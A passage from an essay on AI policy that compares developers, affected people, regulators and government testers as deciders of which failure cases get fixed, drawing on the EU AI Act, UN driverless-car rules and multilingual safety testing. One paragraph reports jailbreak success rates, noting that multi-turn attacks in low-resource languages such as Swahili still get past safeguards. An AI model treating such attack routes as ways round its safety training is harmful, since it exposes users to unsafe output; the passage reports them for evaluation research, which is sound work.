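The European Union's AI Act takes a more general approach. Its Article 10 covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and education. Their data must reflect the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use them, as far as the intended purpose requires. Developers must also look for relevant gaps in the data. In effect, the Act requires developers to take their reference distribution from the place of use. A company that trained a hiring program on German applicants would have to consider how applicants in Portugal differ before selling it there.

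The developer still describes the intended purpose, and for most of the listed uses it checks its own compliance. A company that has never heard of a local habit could honestly report that its data reflects the setting. Nobody knows yet how well the requirement will work, because the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Self-driving cars fall largely outside these data rules because the Act leaves them to vehicle law. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) explains that a system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and that its maker must keep monitoring it after launch. But competence is partly local. A competent driver in Pittsburgh expects the "Pittsburgh Left",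 and one in Zurich knows how to behave around trams.

According to the meeting records in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely more on the maker's safety management, its monitoring and its "safety case" (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) than on required test scenarios. They don't contain a long list of scenarios that every car must pass, so the maker still chooses most of the situations to test.

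Several proposals from April 2026 would let assessors challenge that choice. *ADS* (2026), from the engineering standards body SAE, would let an assessor name scenarios missing from the maker's evidence and ask for more tests. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026) suggests that an assessor's own tests could go to the edge of the operational design domain or beyond. The Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) encourages makers to explain which scenarios they chose for testing a car's fallback response and why that number was enough. It also drops an earlier reference to statistical methods for setting the sample size, so whether the number is sufficient would remain a matter of judgment.

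An assessor's knowledge is especially important when other countries have to accept the assessor's approval. CTV News reports that the forum added identical rules to two older agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a carmaker with approval in one member country can sell the car in the others without further checks. An official in a country without trams could therefore approve a car for cities that have them. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the other agreement, from 1998, which doesn't require countries to accept each other's approvals.

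Even a definition can determine which cases count. In May 2026 the group Sentient Futures proposed that "other road users" should include animals. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and those at the meeting put off the question until July. The draft already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, so makers couldn't ignore kangaroos. But the definition affects every duty that mentions road users, and the people at the meeting had to settle it for both Sweden and Australia.

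The rules are not yet in force, but the forum's officials expect them to take effect in January 2027. A new UN regulation takes effect unless enough countries object within six months (European Commission, 2025). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a new workshop on applying the rules, which first met in October 2026, and plans for a second phase. It also records that NHTSA is collecting comments on voluntary American guidance until July 2027. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the motoring organisation FIA, calls the rules a beginning and says they don't definitively validate the technology.

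### Governments as testers

A government can also test systems itself. Several countries have set up AI safety institutes, which can pay for tests that no company would profit from. These institutes have run joint exercises to share the work. In one, led by Singapore, nine participants including Japan, Kenya and the European Union tested two models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Their report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found that the strength of safeguards varied with language and type of harm, and that AI judges were more reliable in some languages than in others.

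The next exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email, for fraud and leaks of private information. Kenya contributed the Swahili part, which native speakers reviewed and partly wrote. The organisers mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, so the results are more useful for designing tests than for judging which models are safe.

Onuoha and colleagues consider the Kiswahili part serious work but warn against concluding from it that someone has tested safety in Swahili. That part covers none of the six harms in their audit, which include self-harm and hate speech. A test on one subject can make a language look covered, and the companies may then move on.

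Onuoha and colleagues think something similar has already happened with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Swahili jailbreaks drew unsafe answers from a 2023 model about 83% of the time. By 2026, companies had largely blocked attacks made in one translated message, but attacks spread over a conversation in low-resource languages still succeeded between 42% and 71% of the time. Onuoha and colleagues infer that the companies fixed what was easy to benchmark. Attacks spread over a conversation may also be harder to block in any language, but the pattern suggests that whoever writes the public tests influences which problems get fixed.

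Public tools can make it easier for other people to write tests. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) uses free software from the UK's institute to test models on six subjects specific to India. One set of questions tests whether a model will explain how to enrol in Aadhaar, the national identity system, but refuse to help someone fake the identity check. Others can use the institute's software to test for that distinction, even though the institute would have been unlikely to think of it.

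The objection to relying on governments as testers or regulators is that they sometimes cause the harm themselves. A government whose police arrest queer people through dating apps, as in the cases Afsaneh Rigot documents, won't identify those arrests as a harm. Testing institutes also often depend on companies for early access to models and can't block a release themselves.

### How the four compare

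| | Knowledge | Incentive | Accountability | Cost | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The system and its logs | Protect sales and reputation | Owners, customers and, after harm, courts | Low for each case | Every case they record |
| Affected people | Harms they have met | Avoid being hurt | Often none, unless a group chose them | Little money, sometimes much distress | Usually small groups |
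| Regulators | What companies and researchers report | Avoid scandals and complaints about delay | Governments and courts | High, and slow | Every company they regulate |
| Public testers | Test methods and their own countries | Produce useful results, keep access to models | Governments | Moderate | A few models and harms at a time |

Developers can decide fastest and at the lowest cost, but they have the worst incentives. The people who know most about an unfamiliar harm usually can't make anyone act on it. Regulators can compel a company to act but tend to learn of the harm late. These differences are a good reason to split the decision among the three groups.

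### Splitting the decision

When the decision is divided, one party nominates cases, another ranks them and a third can block release. Anyone living in the city could nominate the handcart. A panel independent of the company would rank it against the other 299 reports, and a licensing authority could keep the cars off certain streets until the company had dealt with the top-ranked cases.

The modest standpoint claim is enough to justify open nominations. If people's positions affect what they notice, asking people in more positions should produce a longer list, whether or not any of them sees better than the others. Someone other than the nominators and the developer should rank the cases, because nominators have a reason to think their own cases urgent and the developer has a reason to prefer cheap repairs.

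Letting anyone nominate cases needn't take much engineering time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 300 cases takes an hour to try in a simulator and each failure takes ten working days to repair. One engineer could try them all in about eight weeks, but if the car failed 40, the repairs would take 400 working days. A company can therefore test cases from nearly everyone, and people will mostly argue about which failures to repair first.

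There is little evidence for the full arrangement, but parts of it have existed. In her Belfer Center essay, Rigot says WhatsApp's newer options for disappearing messages came from research on how prosecutors used chats against queer people, and from requests by their lawyers. Outsiders raised the case, and the company decided what to do. But Rigot also describes companies that promised to look into such cases and then did little, and nobody could make them do more.

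In Austin, the school district raised the case, Waymo decided how urgent it was, and NHTSA had the power to order a recall. Waymo declared a recall itself while NHTSA was investigating. The investigation probably contributed to that decision, but there was also a lot of bad publicity, so it's hard to know how much.

With pulse oximeters, all three roles had existed for decades. Researchers reported the problem, and the FDA decided how much testing to ask for and could refuse to clear a device. Yet the reports led to little change for some 30 years. Dividing the roles is evidently not enough if whoever ranks the cases can leave a nomination unanswered. A deadline for responding and a published reason for each rejection would help, although the reasons could still be poor.

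The power to refuse release can also do harm, because banning a service that is safer overall may lead to more injuries. An authority that can only approve or ban will therefore hesitate over a single bad case. The choice is easier for an authority that can restrict streets and hours, for instance around school bus stops.
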